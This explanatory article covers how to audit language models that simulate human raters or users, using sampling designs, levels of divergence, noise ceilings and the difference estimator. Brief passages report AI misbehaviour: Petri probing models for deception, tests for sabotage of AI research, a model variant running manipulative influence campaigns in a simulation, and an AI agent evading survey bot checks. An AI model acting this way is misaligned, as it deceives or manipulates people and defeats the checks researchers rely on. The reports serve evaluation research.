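# Choosing Which Simulated Judgments People Should Check: Human Audit Samples for AI-Simulated Evaluators

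## How people are used to check simulated human judgments

Many questions about AI systems depend on human judgment, such as which of two answers a reader would find more useful, or whether a customer would be satisfied with a chatbot. Researchers used to answer them by asking people. Increasingly, they ask a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer as a person would. A language model used to predict a person's judgments or behaviour is a simulator. The person whose judgment it predicts is the human evaluator, and any difference between the simulator and the evaluator is a divergence. In an audit, people judge some of the same material so that researchers can see where the divergences are and whether they matter.

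*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a simulator's role as a user, writing the human side of a conversation with the system under test, from its role as a rater, judging a system's output in a person's place.

Petri, an open-source tool that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025, uses an automated agent to take the model under test through long conversations with simulated users and tools. The agent looks for tendencies such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests, and another model scores the transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment (its check for unwanted behaviour) of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models tend to sabotage AI research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from August 2026,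 tests models as raters. It asked them which of two AI safety research proposals was better and scored their answers against the preferences of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have matched those preferences on 77%.

The two roles call for different checks, and Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both in *PRISM-X*. They asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk with four versions of a chatbot and rank them. Then they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play each person using a personal profile. In one condition, the simulator read the person's four transcripts and ranked them. In the other, it received the person's instructions, held four conversations of its own and ranked those. Researchers can check simulated rankings of the person's transcripts by counting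 where they differ from the person's own rankings. They can't check the turns of a simulated conversation this way, because the real person's conversation went differently.

Checks on simulated users therefore tend to be looser. In *TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in long conversations, three annotators rated the naturalness of 40 simulated conversations at 4.4 out of 5 on average. The paper rightly notes that such a score does not show that one simulator reproduces the full range of real users.

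### Why human judgments are the scarce part

Human judgments cost more than simulated ones, but the difference depends on the task. For hate speech in TikTok comments, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) puts the cost at 8.3 cents per human label and 0.1 cents per label from the model GPT-5.2. At that price, people could label 10,000 comments for $830, which may be low enough to make a simulator unnecessary. Conversations take longer to read than comments, so human judgments of them cost more. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses figures of $5 per human judgment and $50,000 per round of evaluation, which implies 10,000 judgments per round. A developer who changes the system has to pay for another round.

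Experts cost even more. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences between pairs of legal texts. The paper values their time at $48,500, or about $16 per judgment. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

Collecting even a small set of expert judgments can take a lot of time as well as money. For each research question in TASTE, four researchers scored the proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussions and 68% among the revised preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. A further filter for clear gaps in score left Baig and colleagues with their 92 pairs.

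Claims about people still need human checks as simulators improve, because even a better simulator leaves open whether people would respond the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives an example. A variant of the model with reduced harmlessness training ran influence campaigns in a simulated social media environment and scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic nevertheless classified the result as inconclusive, because the model had come close to the test's maximum score and the campaigns targeted users simulated by Claude. The threshold depends partly on whether a real person comes to trust the model or keeps a changed belief afterwards.

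### Simulated judgments for every item, human judgments for a few

According to Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, researchers commonly justify a simulated rater by collecting expert ratings on a convenience sample, meaning whatever items are at hand, and computing how well the simulator agrees with the experts. If agreement clears some threshold, they set the human ratings aside and rely on the simulator from then on. Kim objects that high agreement does not establish that the simulator and the experts are rating the same thing. Kim also notes that agreement can vary widely within a single study, citing one on empathic communication in which a standard agreement score ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the same task. Kim's final criticism is that researchers seldom justify the size of the sample.

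In Kim's alternative, the simulator first judges every item. The researcher then sets each item's inclusion probability, which is its chance of going to a human evaluator, draws an audit sample using those probabilities, and collects human judgments for the sampled items. The researcher keeps these judgments in the analysis and uses them to correct the simulator's average.

The correction works because the researcher knows why most of the human judgments are missing. When people fail to answer an ordinary survey, the analyst has to guess why, and a wrong guess biases the result. In a two-stage audit, the researcher randomly selects which human judgments to collect, using probabilities recorded beforehand. The corrected average therefore remains valid even if the simulator predicts people badly, though it is less precise. As Kim says, this assumes that human ratings are the gold standard for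 some well-defined quality. Prediction-powered inference, a closely related family of methods, dates from 2023, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists eight later works that apply such ideas to AI evaluation.

People usually check only a small sample of the simulated judgments. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether language models respect the norms of research integrity, had two models judge 21,600 responses, and three people checked 1,000 of them. *TurnFlow* had people check 50 of its automated judgments. At the high end, *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests its method on an artificial stream of 10,000 items and aims to send a fifth of them to people.

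With so few human judgments, a great deal depends on which items get them. There are four main ways to choose:

- In a random audit, every item has the same inclusion probability.
- In a stratified audit, the auditor sorts the items into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and decides how many human judgments each group receives.
- In a targeted audit, the auditor samples more heavily where several simulators disagree with one another or where a simulator reports low confidence.
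- In an adversarial audit, the auditor searches for items, or writes them, in order to make simulator and people differ.

Real audits mix these approaches. For instance, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) sorts a model's outputs into strata by the model's reported confidence and divides the human budget among them. This makes the audit stratified, and also targeted if the low-confidence strata get more than their share.

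### Finding, estimating, testing

The choice among the four should depend on what the audit is for, which people who report "we validated the simulator against human ratings" often leave unclear. If the aim is only to find examples of people disagreeing with the simulator, any way of picking items will do, because a conversation on which people plainly reject the simulator's verdict is an example however the auditor found it. Such examples help auditors repair a prompt or learn which material to distrust.

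Estimating how many simulated judgments diverge from human ones is harder, because it requires knowing each item's inclusion probability, the chance that it was selected for the audit. If 10 of 100 audited items diverge, the full set of 10,000 might contain about 1,000 divergences, or far fewer if the auditor chose items that seemed likely to diverge.

An audit can also test a conclusion drawn from the simulated judgments, such as that users prefer the new version of a product. The auditor must then estimate the specific divergence between simulated and human judgments that the conclusion depends on, which may not be the rate of agreement. The auditor also needs a tolerance margin, which is the largest divergence at which the conclusion would still be acceptable. The margin must be fixed before the audit, because an auditor who sets it after seeing the results can make nearly any simulator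 pass.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, which concerns social scientists who replace experimental participants with language models. Some researchers use simulations for exploration, to decide which hypotheses to test on people. Others show that simulated and human answers match in one setting and then trust the simulator in a related one. Hullman and colleagues argue that even a good match cannot guarantee the absence of systematic bias, and that confirmatory claims need a statistical adjustment based on a sample of human answers. Much the same applies to audits of simulated raters. A few reassuring comparisons may be enough to continue exploring, but they are weak evidence for a published claim about what people prefer.

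### A worked example

Suppose a developer has an old assistant, A, and a new one, B, and wants to know which one people prefer. A simulated rater compares the two on 10,000 conversations and picks B in 5,600. The developer concludes that people prefer B more often than A. The developer has $1,500 to spend on human judgments, enough for 300 at $5 each.

A human judgment here means the verdict that the majority of a large panel would give. This is an idealisation, because a real panel would cost many times $5 per conversation, but it gives each conversation one definite human answer and sets aside disagreement among individual raters.

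The conversations fall into three groups. Most are ordinary requests. In 1,500 the user asks for advice, and in 500 the user writes in a non-standard dialect. The auditors can see which group a conversation belongs to, but they do not know how often people and simulator part ways in it. The true figures are these:

| Group | Conversations | Simulator picks B, people prefer A | Simulator picks A, people prefer B | Agreement | Net change in B's total |
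|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8,000 | 300 | 100 | 95% | −200 |
| Advice | 1,500 | 300 | 0 | 80% | −300 |
| Non-standard dialect | 500 | 200 | 0 | 60% | −200 |
| All | 10,000 | 800 | 100 | 91% | −700 |

The numbers are invented but plausible. In *SciIntBench*, the two model judges agreed with the human majority on 90.8% and 91.5% of the responses that could be compared. For the dialect group, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were particularly poor proxies for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

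People prefer B, the new assistant, in only 5,600 − 800 + 100 = 4,900 of the 10,000 conversations. That is 49%, compared with 56% according to the simulator. The developer's conclusion is therefore false, even though the simulator and people agree on 9,100 conversations, a rate of 91% that would satisfy many researchers.

The conclusion can be wrong despite high agreement because the agreement rate fixes the number of divergences, here 900, but not their direction. If all 900 had run from A to B, with the simulation choosing A and people choosing B, people would have preferred B in 6,500 cases. If all had run from B to A, people would have preferred B in 4,700. The conclusion holds only if fewer than 750 of the 900 run from B to A, and in the example 800 do. The direction would stop mattering only if agreement exceeded 94%, which means fewer than 600 divergences, because B would then keep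 its majority even if every divergence ran from B to A.

*PRISM-X* reports a milder error. When the simulator ranked people's own transcripts, the estimated strengths of the four chatbots correlated at 0.99 with those estimated from human rankings, but the top two were in the wrong order. People only slightly preferred one of those two to the other, so Kirk and colleagues can reasonably say that the simulator recovered the broad hierarchy. However, anyone using the simulated rankings to choose between the top two would have chosen the wrong one.

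The example also shows that an audit sample suited to one of the three jobs can be unsuited to the others. An auditor who used all 300 judgments on randomly drawn dialect conversations could expect plenty of examples of divergence, about 120. But that 40% rate would be far too high as an estimate for the whole pool, where the true rate is 9%. As a test of the conclusion, the same audit would understate the effect of the simulator's errors. Correcting the dialect group alone lowers B's total from 5,600 to 5,400, still a comfortable majority, and correcting the advice group as well lowers it to 5,100. B loses its majority only when the auditor also counts the net 200 cases among the 8,000 ordinary conversations, which an auditor has the least reason to check because the simulator is right 95% of the time.

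## What counts as a divergence between simulator and people

In the worked example, the simulator and people agree on 91% of conversations, yet the developer's conclusion is false. Agreement describes single conversations and the conclusion describes the whole pool, so an auditor has to say at which level a divergence occurs. Five levels cover most uses of simulated judgments:

| Level | What the auditor compares | In the worked example |
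|---|---|---|
| Item | The two answers to the same item | They differ on 900 of 10,000 conversations |
| Distribution | The share of each answer | B gets 56% from the simulator, 49% from people |
| Subgroup | The same shares within one group | The simulator overstates B by 2.5 points in ordinary conversations, 20 in advice, 40 in dialect |
| Effect or ranking | The size of a difference, or an order | B leads A by 12 points, or trails by 2 |
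| Conclusion | The claim or decision that follows | "People prefer B" is false |

The developer makes a single comparison between two possible answers, so the distribution, the effect and the conclusion all depend on one number, B's share. In most studies, no single number determines all three.

### How the levels come apart

Errors on single items can cancel. If 450 of the 900 divergences favoured A and 450 favoured B, the simulator would still be wrong on 900 conversations, but the simulator and people would both give B 56%.

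Something close to this happened in a test of persuasion. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite counterarguments and mark the replies that change their mind. Each pair had one successful and one unsuccessful reply, and eight language models judged each reply separately. MiniMax-M2.5 misjudged 43.5% of the replies, but its false alarms (21.8%) and misses (21.7%) balanced, so its estimate of the success rate was about 50%, which is correct. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite misjudged only slightly more replies, 45.6%, but most of its errors were false alarms, so its estimate was about 80%.

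A simulator can also match the majority on every item and still miss the distribution of people's answers. If 70% of people would prefer B in each conversation and the simulator always picks B, it gives B 100% of the votes instead of 70%. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found a related gap in operations management. The largest Qwen model reproduced the outcomes of the hypothesis tests in seven of nine laboratory experiments, but the models did less well at reproducing the spread of people's answers.

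Errors in different groups can offset each other too. If the simulator overstated B by 200 conversations in the dialect group and understated it by 200 in the advice group, the total would be correct even though the count for each group was wrong.

A simulator can estimate an effect correctly even when its scores are wrong. If it rates every answer one point too high on a ten-point scale, every score is wrong, but the difference between A and B is exactly right. A simulator can also reach the right conclusion from a badly estimated effect. If people gave B 51% instead of 49%, the simulator would overstate B's lead by ten points but still identify the right winner.

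The more worrying case is when a few divergences reverse the conclusion. If the simulator picked B in 5,010 of 10,000 conversations and people picked it in 4,990, the conclusion would reverse with as few as 20 divergences, or 99.8% agreement. A simulator that reproduced every person's answer to every item would be right at all five levels. For any other simulator, a good score at one level is weak evidence about the others.

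### Errors that line up with the comparison

How much errors affect a conclusion depends on where they fall. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when researchers have a model label documents and then run a regression on the labels to estimate how an outcome varies with other characteristics. In their simulated data, the labels were 90% accurate, but the regression was still substantially biased. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 40% of the time, instead of 95%.

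One of their illustrations is a study of whether hate speech varies with the partisanship of the person posting. Some invented numbers show how the bias arises. Take 1,000 posts from supporters of each of two parties, with 200 hateful posts on each side. The model labels 90% of each party's posts correctly. For the first party all 100 errors are false alarms, so the model finds 300 hateful posts. For the second all 100 are misses, so it finds 100. The labels show a gap of 20 percentage points between parties that do not differ at all. In general:

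estimated gap = true gap + (average error in group 1 − average error in group 2)

A false alarm counts as +1 and a miss as −1, so the estimate here is 0 + (0.10 − (−0.10)) = 0.20. With 90% accuracy, the average error in each group can be up to 10 points in either direction, so the error in the gap between groups can reach 20 points. Many effects that social scientists study are smaller than that.

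Egami and colleagues point out that model labels are safe to use alone only if their errors average zero at every value of the variable under study, which is rare. Even errors unrelated to party can violate this condition. If the true rates for the two parties are 30% and 10% and the model mislabels a random tenth of all posts, the estimated rates will be 34% and 18%, and the gap will shrink from 20 points to 16.

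Adding labels from a biased simulator makes the confidence interval less likely to contain the true value. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so it narrows as labels accumulate but stays centred on the wrong value. With a bias of *b* and a standard error of *s*, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value with probability about Φ(1.96 − *b*/*s*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If bias is the only problem, coverage of 40% means a bias of about 2.2 standard errors. Four times as many labels would halve the standard error and reduce coverage to below 1%. In the worked example, the usual interval around the simulator's 56% runs from 55% to 57%, well above the true 49%.

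There, 800 of the 900 errors favour B, so they bias the choice of assistant. Chen and colleagues' results suggest one way this could happen. Replies that brought in new material were more likely to change people's minds (odds ratio 1.15), but the models judged such replies less persuasive (0.91). If B keeps closer to the user's wording than A does, a simulator with this tendency will favour B for a reason that people do not share. A difference in length would be less of a problem, because longer replies did better with both people and models.

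### Effects reproduced and effects invented

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, ran an unusually large test of whether simulators reproduce experimental effects. They drew 50 articles at random from five psychology and management journals, excluding studies that a model could not take part in. Three models then simulated the participants in the articles' 156 scenario-based experiments, matching the original sample sizes. The effects tested included main effects, which are the effects of a single factor, and interactions, in which one factor's effect depends on another. An effect counted as reproduced if the original was statistically significant and the simulated one was significant in the same direction.

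| | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects reproduced | 73% | 81% | 76% |
| Interactions reproduced | 46% | 62% | 63% |
| Main effects not significant in people but significant in the simulation | 68% | 80% | 83% |

The last row makes the result in the first row much less impressive, because a simulator that found significance everywhere would reproduce every real effect whose direction it got right. GPT-4 found 81% of all main effects significant, compared with 73% in the human studies. Taken together and ignoring direction, these figures imply that when GPT-4 reported a significant main effect, the human study had found one about 78% of the time, barely above the 73% expected without running the simulation.

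Cui and colleagues suggest that simulated participants, who don't get tired or distracted, may reveal real effects that noisy human answers hide. This probably explains some of the null results. But the average difference between experimental conditions was also 147% larger in GPT-4's answers than in people's. Distraction can shrink a difference, but about 60% of the human participants would have had to ignore the scenario altogether to account for a gap that large. Exaggeration by the model seems the likelier explanation for most of the gap.

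The results also varied by topic, and differently for each model. GPT-4 reproduced 42% of main effects in studies involving race and 77% of the others. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 78% and 81%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An auditor who has found one simulator's weak spots can't assume that another simulator has the same ones.

These models are old, and newer ones may do better. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) trains its model on 63 studies from Cui and colleagues' collection, so the human results from those studies can no longer serve as an independent test of that model.

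### One simulation, right and wrong at different levels

PRISM-X, in which GPT-4o played each of 530 people, allows simulated and human judgments to be compared at several levels within one study. The four chatbots were an off-the-shelf Llama model, a Llama model with information about the user in its instructions, one trained on many people's pooled preferences, and one trained to adapt to each person's preferences. People liked the two trained versions best and the one with added instructions least. Both simulations reproduced this broad order.

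The match was poor for individuals. Kirk and colleagues measured it with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 on average when one is random, and −1 when one reverses the other. GPT-4o scored 0.22 when it ranked a person's transcripts and 0.11 when it held its own conversations. In these two setups, it named the person's favourite chatbot 40% and 32% of the time, respectively, compared with 25% for guessing.

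The simulation that matched individuals less well put all four chatbots in the right order, while the better one swapped the top two. The swap matters little, since people's own rankings did not reliably separate those two, but it does show that a simulation can be more accurate about individuals without being more accurate about rankings.

One very large error in the simulation did little harm to the ranking. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first chatbot on the list best in 45% of trials and the last chatbot best in 7%. People chose the chatbots in those positions 24% and 29% of the time. Kirk and colleagues had shuffled the order in every trial, so the bias helped each chatbot about equally. If they had listed the chatbots in the same order throughout, the first one would have had a large and undeserved advantage.

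Other conclusions did not hold in the simulation. Human users talked about abortion, immigration and recent news, while GPT-4o tended to raise stock policy debates such as universal basic income. When a human user became more flattering, the chatbot tended to become more flattering in its next turn (a coefficient of 0.15), but in simulated conversations it tended to become less flattering (−0.08). The simulation ranked the chatbots correctly, yet it would have given a researcher the wrong answer about whether users and chatbots draw each other into flattery. Kirk and colleagues note that their method, giving GPT-4o a written profile, is common but fairly simple, and that more advanced simulators may do better.

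### The human noise ceiling

People disagree with one another and with their own earlier answers, so the human answer is not the fixed standard assumed so far. Suppose a simulator gives the panel majority's verdict on every conversation, and the auditor checks each verdict with one person who disagrees with the majority 20% of the time. The simulator will appear to be wrong 20% of the time even though it has made no mistakes. The human noise ceiling is the best expected score a perfect simulator could get against a given set of human judgments, and in this example it is 80%.

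An imperfect simulator's score falls as well. If it matches the majority with probability *a*, and the person departs from the majority with probability *e*, then

expected agreement = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

With the worked example's 91% and a departure rate *e* of 20%, an auditor would see about 75% agreement. An auditor who knows *e* can recover the 91%, but only if people's departures are independent of the simulator's errors. That is doubtful, because conversations that divide people may well be ones the simulator gets wrong.

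Asking several people about each conversation and taking their majority raises the ceiling. If each person departs independently 20% of the time, the ceiling rises to 90% with three people and 94% with five.

Some researchers divide the simulator's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that built simulated versions of 1,000 people from long interviews. The simulations were 85% as accurate at predicting people's survey answers as the people were at repeating those answers two weeks later. A second study, on economic behaviour, reached 88%. Such ratios avoid penalising the simulator for people's inconsistency, but a reader can easily mistake them for accuracy. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a simulator with a ratio of 85% predicts only 68% of answers correctly.

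The ceiling also depends on how the researcher measures it. In PRISM-X, people's rankings of the chatbots matched the scores they had given the same chatbots in the same trial with a tau of 0.57, compared with 0.22 for GPT-4o. A second ranking weeks later would probably have matched less well, which would have lowered the ceiling and put the simulator closer to it.

Noise affects the estimate of B's total much less than it affects agreement on single conversations. With one person per conversation and a departure rate of 20%, B's expected share of the human vote moves from 49% to 49.4%, because departures in one direction nearly balance those in the other. The measured gap between people and simulator shrinks from 7 points to 6.6, while agreement drops from 91% to 75%. An auditor who looked only at agreement might blame the simulator for ordinary human disagreement and still miss the 7-point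 gap that reverses the conclusion. The departures nearly balance only if people are equally likely to depart in either direction. If they were more likely to depart towards B, say because it always appeared first on their screens, the estimated total would be wrong too.

### More items or more raters

With 300 human judgments, an auditor could ask one person about each of 300 conversations, or three people about each of 100. To compare the options, score a vote for B as 1 and a vote for A as 0, for people and simulator alike. The auditor wants the average difference between human and simulated votes. For *n* randomly drawn items with *m* raters each, that average has a variance of

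σ²(items)/*n* + σ²(raters)/(*nm*)

σ²(items) measures how much the gap between the average human vote and the simulator's vote varies from item to item, and σ²(raters) measures how much people differ on the same item. Adding raters per item shrinks only the second term, while adding items shrinks both. So if every judgment costs the same, one rater per item always gives the most precise estimate.

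In the worked example, with people who depart from the majority 20% of the time, σ²(items) is about 0.09 and σ²(raters) is 0.16. The 300 judgments then give these standard errors:

| Conversations | Raters for each | Standard error of the average difference |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 3 | 3.8 points |
| 60 | 5 | 4.5 points |

More raters can be the better buy when each new item has a cost of its own, for instance because someone has to hold a conversation before anyone can judge it. If an item costs *c* to prepare and each judgment costs *r*, the most precise number of raters per item is

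*m* = √[ (σ²(raters)/σ²(items)) × (*c*/*r*) ]

With the figures above, $20 to prepare a conversation and $5 per judgment, this comes to 2.7, or about three raters.

Extra raters are also the only option when the items run out, as with the 92 pairs of research proposals in TASTE. And the auditor needs them for any claim about single items, such as how often the simulator contradicts the majority, because one person's vote is a poor guide to what the majority thinks. Even an auditor who only wants the total should have two people judge some of the items, because otherwise the auditor can't tell human disagreement from divergence.

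### Questions without a single right answer

The idea of a ceiling assumes a majority view that individuals sometimes miss, but on some questions people are divided. If half prefer A and half prefer B, no answer can agree with more than half of them, and the majority verdict depends on who was on the panel.

Agreement with individual people is a poor way to choose a simulator that is meant to match the distribution of their preferences. Suppose a share *p* of people prefer B in some conversation. A simulator that picks B with probability *p* reproduces the human distribution exactly, but it agrees with a randomly chosen person with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 68% when *p* is 80%. A simulator that always picks B agrees 80% of the time, so an auditor who goes by agreement will choose the one with the wrong distribution. When people split evenly, both simulators agree with a random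 person half the time, and only their total wins for B show the difference. Over 1,000 evenly split conversations, the simulator that always picks B gives B 1,000 wins, while people would give it about 500.

A single person may also find more than one answer reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It arises when the instructions leave room for interpretation, such as when raters must say whether a comment is toxic without a precise definition of "toxic".

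Suppose 20% of raters think only "yes" is reasonable, 50% think only "no" is, and 30% would accept either. If everyone must choose one answer and the 30% split evenly, 35% will answer "yes" and 65% "no". A group in which 35% accepted only "yes" and 65% accepted only "no" would produce the same result, so we can't tell from forced choices how many people would have accepted both. A simulator that matched the first group exactly, except that it chose "yes" whenever either answer was acceptable, would answer "yes" 50% of the time. It would appear to be off by 15 points, although it differed from people only in how it broke ties.

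Guerdan and colleagues scored nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, both against forced choices and against the full set of answers that raters would accept. Models chosen by their forced-choice scores performed up to 31% worse. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked second to last, although Mistral Small was the best model when scored against the full set of acceptable answers.

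That reversal depends partly on an assumption Guerdan and colleagues made about what share of the people who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They needed this assumption because the original labellers had given only forced choices. In a version of the analysis with five models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best choice if the share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small if it was 30% or more. The general point is better supported than the particular ranking, because no analysis of forced choices can recover which other labels people would have accepted.

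As a remedy, Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding an option, such as "maybe", and telling people to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable. This takes little effort if the auditor does it in advance. In the worked example, the auditor would let people call a conversation a tie and decide beforehand how ties count towards the claim that people prefer B.

### Whose judgments, and whether they are human

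The raters should be the people the conclusion is about. If the developer claims that users prefer B, the audit needs users, because a panel of experts in dialogue design would answer a different question. Chen and colleagues' persuasion data are unusually good in this respect because the people whose views were challenged reported whether they had changed their minds. Perspective also affected the models' judgments, and all eight models were harder to persuade as outside observers than when playing the person who had posted.

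Even with the right people, the auditor has to decide which of their responses counts as a preference. In PRISM-X, the scores people gave and the price they would pay for a subscription identified the same favourite chatbot 72% of the time. Their stated preferences matched their behaviour, such as which chatbot they wrote to first, only 30–39% of the time. A simulator could therefore do well against one of these measures and badly against another.

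Most audits recruit paid participants online, and some of those participants may not be answering for themselves. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completed surveys with coherent, plausible answers and got past the usual quality checks. ResearchDMR replied that passing one survey is much easier than building a credible account history on a recruitment platform and avoiding detection across many surveys.

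Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 preprint by Andrew Gordon and colleagues that tried to measure how often AI agents actually do this. Across 12 recruitment companies, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses contained text that a person had probably not written. At a thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk, the figure was about 16% of 400 responses. Many of the flagged answers were poor, and Gordon suspects scripted bots more than chatbots.

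The low figures are reassuring but not conclusive. Prolific, which recruits survey participants, employs Gordon, paid for the study and made the detection tool. Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the tool. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 AI-completed surveys, but those came from four widely available AI products and one agent that Prolific had built, so the trial is weak evidence of how well the tool would catch agents that outsiders design to escape detection. The participants also had high approval ratings from earlier work, so the figures might be higher in a less selective sample.

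AI-written answers can distort an audit if they resemble the simulator's own. If a share *c* of the supposedly human judgments repeat what the simulator would say, the measured divergence shrinks to (1 − *c*) times its true size. With *c* at 1%, the worked example hardly changes. At 16%, the gap of 7 points shrinks to 5.9, B's estimated share rises from 49% to 50.1%, and the audit fails to catch a false conclusion. Measured agreement would also rise from 91% to above 92%, so the contaminated audit would look slightly better than one with only human judgments.

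Careless people distort an audit differently, by adding disagreement that does not come from simulator error. They may also be more common than AI agents. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research by Litman that found many apparent bots were people abroad with little English who filled in surveys for money.

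*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested two ways for an AI system to learn a user's writing style from the user's edits. Of the 64 people who finished the task, 30 remained after the study excluded 18 for working too fast and 16 for leaving the first summary unedited. With simulated users, both methods quickly beat a system that learned nothing. With people, only one method improved over time, in a group of eight who had mostly just cut sentences. Gröner and Chiou suspect fatigue and do not conclude that this method is better. The simulated and human findings clearly differ, but if the eight were just tired, part of the difference comes from the human data. However, real users also get tired of editing, and a simulator that never gets tired would miss that effect.

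## Random audits

The simplest way to choose an audit sample is at random. In a simple random sample of *n* items from a pool of *N*, every possible set of *n* items is equally likely, so every item has the same inclusion probability, *n*/*N*. In the worked example, a computer randomly picks 300 of the 10,000 conversations, and the auditor sends those to people. Each conversation has a 3% chance of selection, regardless of its topic or the simulator's confidence.

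As in any two-stage audit, known inclusion probabilities keep the result valid however bad the simulator is. The 10,000 gaps between human and simulated verdicts are fixed, and only the selection of which ones the auditor sees is random, so the margin of error comes from the draw alone. A convenience sample has no such guarantee. If short conversations are easier to collect and the simulator does better on them, the simulator will look better than it is, and the auditor can't tell from the sample by how much.

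The guarantee also fails if raters do not judge every conversation drawn. If they can skip conversations they find long or confusing, a conversation's chance of being judged depends on its difficulty, and the auditor no longer knows that chance. Replacing skipped conversations with easier ones keeps the sample at its planned size but does not solve this problem.

### The chance of catching a rare failure

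Suppose a share *p* of the pool has some particular fault, such as a sarcastic "thanks" that the simulator took for satisfaction. One random draw misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So

chance of catching at least one case = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a cluster of 50 bad cases in 10,000, *p* is 0.5%, and a random sample of 300 judgments includes at least one bad case about 78% of the time. Raising that probability to 95% requires *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(0.995), or about 598 judgments. A real audit never draws the same conversation twice, which lowers the requirement to about 580.

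The chance depends heavily on the size of the cluster. An auditor who checks 300 judgments has about a 95% chance of finding at least one case from a cluster of 100, but only a 26% chance for a cluster of 10. An auditor who finds one case may still miss the pattern. An audit of 300 contains 1.5 of the 50 bad cases on average and has only a 44% chance of containing two or more. A single case would be easy to overlook among the roughly 27 divergences expected in the worked example.

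The same formula applies when none of *n* audited items diverges. The largest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is then the *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, *p* is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 300 audited judgments show no divergence, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 100 conversations in the pool.

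Whether 1% matters depends on the claim. The developer's conclusion would still hold with 100 divergences, because B keeps its majority as long as fewer than 600 conversations diverge. Finding no divergence in 49 random conversations would be enough to support that limit at 95% confidence. But if the simulator were checking whether a chatbot had responded safely to users in crisis, 100 undetected errors could be far too many. Finding no divergences in the sample also gives a looser limit for small groups than for the whole pool. About 15 of the 300 conversations would be in the non-standard dialect, and if none of them diverged, the divergence rate in that group could still be as high as about 18%.

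### Correcting the simulator's average

An auditor can use the same 300 judgments to estimate B's true share. Let *y* be the human verdict on a conversation and *z* the simulated one, each counting 1 for B and 0 for A. Over the whole pool,

average of *y* = average of *z* + average of (*y* − *z*)

The auditor knows the average of *z* exactly, because the simulator judged every conversation. Only the average gap is unknown, and the audit sample provides an estimate of it:

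corrected estimate = average of *z* over all *N* items + average of (*y* − *z*) over the *n* audited items

In a typical draw of 300, the simulator picks B while people prefer A in 24 conversations, and the reverse happens in 3. The average gap is (3 − 24)/300 = −0.07, so the corrected estimate is 0.56 − 0.07 = 0.49, which is B's true share.

Individual draws will miss 0.49 by varying amounts, but not consistently in one direction. Each conversation's gap enters the sum with probability *n*/*N*, so the sum over the audited conversations is, on average, *n*/*N* times the sum over the pool. Dividing by *n* therefore gives, on average, the pool's average gap. This holds for gaps of any size, and also when inclusion probabilities differ, as long as the auditor divides each gap by that conversation's probability, adds the results, and divides the sum by *N*.

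Survey statisticians have used this method, the difference estimator, since the 1970s. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) gives its general form and notes that it is unbiased regardless of prediction quality. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI predictions of survey answers and extends it to surveys with weighted respondents.

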